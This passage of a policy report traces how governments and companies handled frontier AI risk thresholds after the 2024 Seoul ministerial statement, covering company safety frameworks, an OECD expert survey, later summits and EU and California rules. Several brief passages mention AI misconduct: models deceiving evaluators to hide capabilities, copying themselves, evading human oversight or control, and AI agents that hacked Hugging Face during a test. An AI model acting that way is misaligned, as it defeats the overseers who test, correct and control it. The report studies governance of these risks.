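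A company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, so that none of them controls the total. Outside checks would also help. Breaches are harder to detect when the risk is evasion of oversight, because a model that can deceive its evaluators might hide the ability they are testing for. Raman and colleagues would therefore set the threshold for self-copying several steps before a model can do it.

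A limit has no effect if the company carries on after crossing it. Whether companies would stop depends largely on what they have written in their safety frameworks, the policies they promised in Seoul to publish.

### What the company frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

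A risk threshold requires both a probability and a severity, and no company stated the risk it would accept in those terms. A few met part of this requirement. xAI, for instance, specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said how likely such an event would have to be.

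Capability thresholds were more common but often vague. Several companies used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful, and the ministers' own phrase, "meaningfully assist", has the same problem. A later test of an Amazon model by Gupta and colleagues was more specific, counting uplift as material only if it was at least a tenth of the grading scale.

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may proceed after a breach. But most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and the company's leadership usually had final authority. Measures against loss of control, the second risk the ministers named, were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%.

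Some companies also loosened their commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, then replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' models in its release decisions, which makes the build-up of risk shown in the worked example more likely. In a later revision of their study, Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. A company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, and this is probably the most serious practical objection to thresholds that each company sets for itself.

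The scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by a member of SaferAI's team. The researchers also graded published documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Even so, the wording of the frameworks matters more than it did in 2024, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones.

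### What experts told the OECD

Most experts in an OECD survey did not want companies to set thresholds alone. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take the survey in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest mean score, −1.43. Having governments alone set them scored −0.42, while having panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people do so scored 1.08. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest score, 1.56.

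The experts were less sure how binding a threshold should be. They agreed that a company should stop development and deployment if a model crosses a red line (1.27). But they were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues take a similar position, as expected, since Schuett co-wrote both papers.

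Respondents from the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their background, differed most from the others on these statements:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute should identify systems that need closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models with openly available weights should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| A company should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
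| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Three of the five statements would mean more outside scrutiny or extra rules for developers, so self-interest may explain part of the gap. But the private-sector group was small, and these five statements are not a fair sample of the 98 because they are the ones with the largest differences.

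A parallel public consultation drew 45 participants. Of these, 25 called training compute an imperfect guide to risk, and 26 wanted other thresholds alongside it. Three thought it was enough by itself.

Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and so may have implied that they are. The high scores show what experts want from thresholds if governments or companies adopt them, but are weak evidence that governments or companies should adopt them. At the November 2024 meeting, where the researchers presented early results, some experts questioned when thresholds are the right tool. They suggested that a threshold suits a danger that rises sharply past some point, as with a speed limit, but nobody has shown that AI risks rise this way.

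The OECD presented the survey on 7 February 2025 at an official side event organised with AISI, then the AI Safety Institute. The full results appeared in August, six months after the Paris summit. According to the event's programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), specialists in nuclear and aviation safety joined speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. They found it hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, and warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. The OECD's account of the event proposes no threshold and lists what to do when a model crosses one among the open questions.

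## How the statement was received, and what later summits did

The ministers had less than nine months to produce their threshold proposals, but few of the public reactions in May 2024 were about thresholds.

### Reactions in May 2024

Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said in the government's press release that the Seoul agreements began "Phase Two" of the UK's AI safety agenda, in which the world would take "concrete steps" to become more resilient.

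In the same release, Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, instead emphasized safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, and promised closer cooperation among AI safety institutes. That promise was easier to keep, because institutes can compare test methods without agreeing on how much risk is too much.

Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, went further in the ministers' session. He urged governments to agree on international red lines, test for early warning signs wherever companies build frontier AI, and prepare shared responses for when a model crosses a threshold. These responses could include further safety research and human oversight until the model was "proven safe". Because a model could cross one of Tse's red lines and later be cleared, the lines are closer to thresholds than to outright bans. The ministers also planned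 thresholds, but did not agree on what governments would do once a model crossed one.

Others thought the whole approach too weak. In The Washington Times (2024), Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project said that voluntary company pledges would not solve "a problem as enormous as this one". He also worried about authoritarian governments gaining control of the most advanced AI, which the ministers' weapons example does not cover. In a video address to the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of disinformation, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, none of which the ministers had named as a severe risk.

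### Paris and the missed deadline

No government appears to have published a threshold proposal by the time of the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the OECD's survey and panel had not produced one either. Shortly before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft of the summit statement that contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. Two think-tank accounts written after the summit, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, mention no threshold proposal. Governments may have exchanged ideas in private.

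The companies did better. According to CSIS, many of those that promised safety frameworks in Seoul kept their promise, although none presented its framework at the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary, recalls that participants hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris.

Under the draft that Transformer printed, dated 30 January, the signatories would "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They would also keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The draft does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or AI systems that evade human oversight.

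The signatories of the final statement also only noted the commitments. In an early draft they had promised "clear monitoring" of progress on them, according to Hersey's (2025) MLex comment piece, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. Negotiators had probably cut this promise by 30 January, since the leaked draft already has the weaker wording. Keeping it might not have saved the threshold plan, because "voluntary commitments" most naturally refers to the companies' promises. Hersey adds that the negotiators also dropped the work of the network of AI safety institutes, which Lee had emphasised in Seoul.

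Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, though both had signed in Seoul under earlier governments. A UK spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

The American reasons are less certain. According to CSIS, the US government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the US had also insisted on leaving out any mention of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

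If these accounts are right, the two governments wanted opposite changes. A statement with thresholds for severe risks would have partly met the British objection, but the United States would probably have found it harder to sign.

### Was Paris a wasted opportunity?

Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Anne Bouverot, who led it for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

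A commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, defends the change of direction. It argues that the earlier summits focused on speculative, long-term dangers, and that Paris turned to problems people already face, such as the effects of AI on jobs, consumers and competition. The commentary quotes Vance's warning that large, established companies may ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors.

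The defence is partly persuasive. The Seoul ministers' two examples do not cover lost jobs or market power, which matter more to many governments than a biological attack that has not happened. But governments could have added these subjects without abandoning the thresholds. The Paris draft also contained little on present harms. Its main measure on jobs, for instance, was a network of observatories to study the effects of AI.

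Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees with part of the defence. He wants future summits to leave extreme risks to a separate, narrower process, because combining them with inclusion and social harms would weaken the results on both. The size of the Paris summit supports his argument. Bletchley had about 100 participants from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS says this growth made consensus much harder. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end.

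### New Delhi

The next summit, which India hosted in February 2026, moved further from the Seoul plan. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The table compares it with the Seoul paragraphs on severe risks.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (1.3) | Help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks | Not mentioned |
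| Human oversight (1.4) | Evasion of oversight could pose severe risks | Not mentioned |
| Thresholds (W3) | Governments plan to identify them with companies, civil society and academics | Not mentioned |
| What governments support | Appropriate mitigations for severe risks | "Industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation" |

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers came closest to the Seoul plan when they noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Developers could use it to share tests for dangerous capabilities, but the declaration does not mention such tests.

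The passage did not change in the last days of negotiation. A draft of 10 February, circulated within the EU as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same wording.

Safety did come up at the summit itself, where Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The network of safety institutes had also survived, and Brookings notes that the American institute, since renamed, still convenes it.

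The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. The number of endorsers grew after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported 91 in the second half of March. An undated list of 89 on an Indian embassy's website includes 25 of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul, but not Nigeria or Türkiye.

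Brookings offers a hopeful reading of this broad support. The US government had refused to sign in Paris, and one of its officials said in New Delhi that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The US endorsement might show that it is open to voluntary cooperation. On that reading, governments now have a forum that includes both leading AI powers and could later return to harder subjects.

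The other reading is that so many governments agreed because the text required so little of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no concrete commitments. The embassy's list includes Russia and Ukraine as well as Iran and Israel, which also suggests that endorsing it required very little. This reading fits the text better than the hopeful one, which depends on what the same governments do next and got little support from events at the UN later that year.

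### Calls for binding limits

While the summits moved away from severe risks, campaigners and some governments took them up elsewhere. In September 2025, scientists, former politicians and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them enforceable. Their examples of possible red lines included AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction and systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. These examples overlapped with much of what the Seoul ministers had named, but the campaigners want prohibitions, which the ministers had not planned.

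A year later, governments made a demand closer to the campaign's. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) appears to cover the same declaration, which it describes as a call for binding safety measures.

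The governments could point to a recent incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test OpenAI ran that summer. A UN scientific panel cited the incident on the same day and warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. About four times as many governments had endorsed the voluntary New Delhi text as supported the September declaration, and the United States, home to many of the leading developers, opposed binding rules. Rather than wait for a treaty, Aguirre wants each country to license AI companies itself and bar those that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market.

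The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face made a more modest proposal when they briefed the UN Security Council that week. They asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments would need something like common tests to apply a shared risk threshold, though these tests would not establish how much risk is acceptable.

In October the UN Human Rights Council also passed its first resolution on AI, warning of the threats AI poses (Swissinfo, *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI*, 2026).

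### What is planned for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to encourage its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Severe risks could fit under the second, but the announcement does not name them. The organisers have left the programme open to developments in the field, and will consult governments, companies, researchers and civil society beforehand.

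Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members of all parliamentary groups in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, had demanded that the summit put global AI risks at the centre. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, writes in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that the Swiss government hesitated at first over the groups' joint motion but now recommends that parliament accept it. He himself wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for chemical and biological hazards, and independent testing of models that developers now largely check themselves.

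The government has been less willing to pursue a treaty. In November it opposed a separate motion by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The motion, "International rules for severe AI risks" (translated title), would have Switzerland use the summit to start a process towards a legally binding agreement. Inside IT reports that the government shares some of de Ventura's concern. The government's two positions suggest that it would accept a more ambitious summit but does not want to commit in advance to seeking a treaty.

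### The two risks in European and Californian law

Lawmakers and regulators have gone further than the summits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a binding law. Both the code and SB 53 cover the two risks the ministers named and add cyberattacks.

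| | Seoul statement | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical and biological; help to non-state actors | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; not limited to non-state actors | The same four kinds; expert-level help to anyone |
| Control | A model evades human oversight | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
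| Cyberattacks | Not named | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Amount of harm | Not stated | No fixed figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |

The EU code also lists harmful manipulation of large groups of people or of important decision-makers. The ministers mentioned manipulation only as a way for AI systems to evade oversight.

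The overlap does not show that either text derives from the Seoul statement. The EU's governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers met, and its preamble already mentioned weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves. The G7's code of conduct had listed similar dangers in 2023.

California's SB 53 puts a number on the harm, which the ministers had not done, but it doesn't specify how likely that harm must be. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a common capability threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and companies that sign the EU code must define their own measurable levels of risk. Individual companies are therefore left to do much of the work that the ministers had planned to do together.
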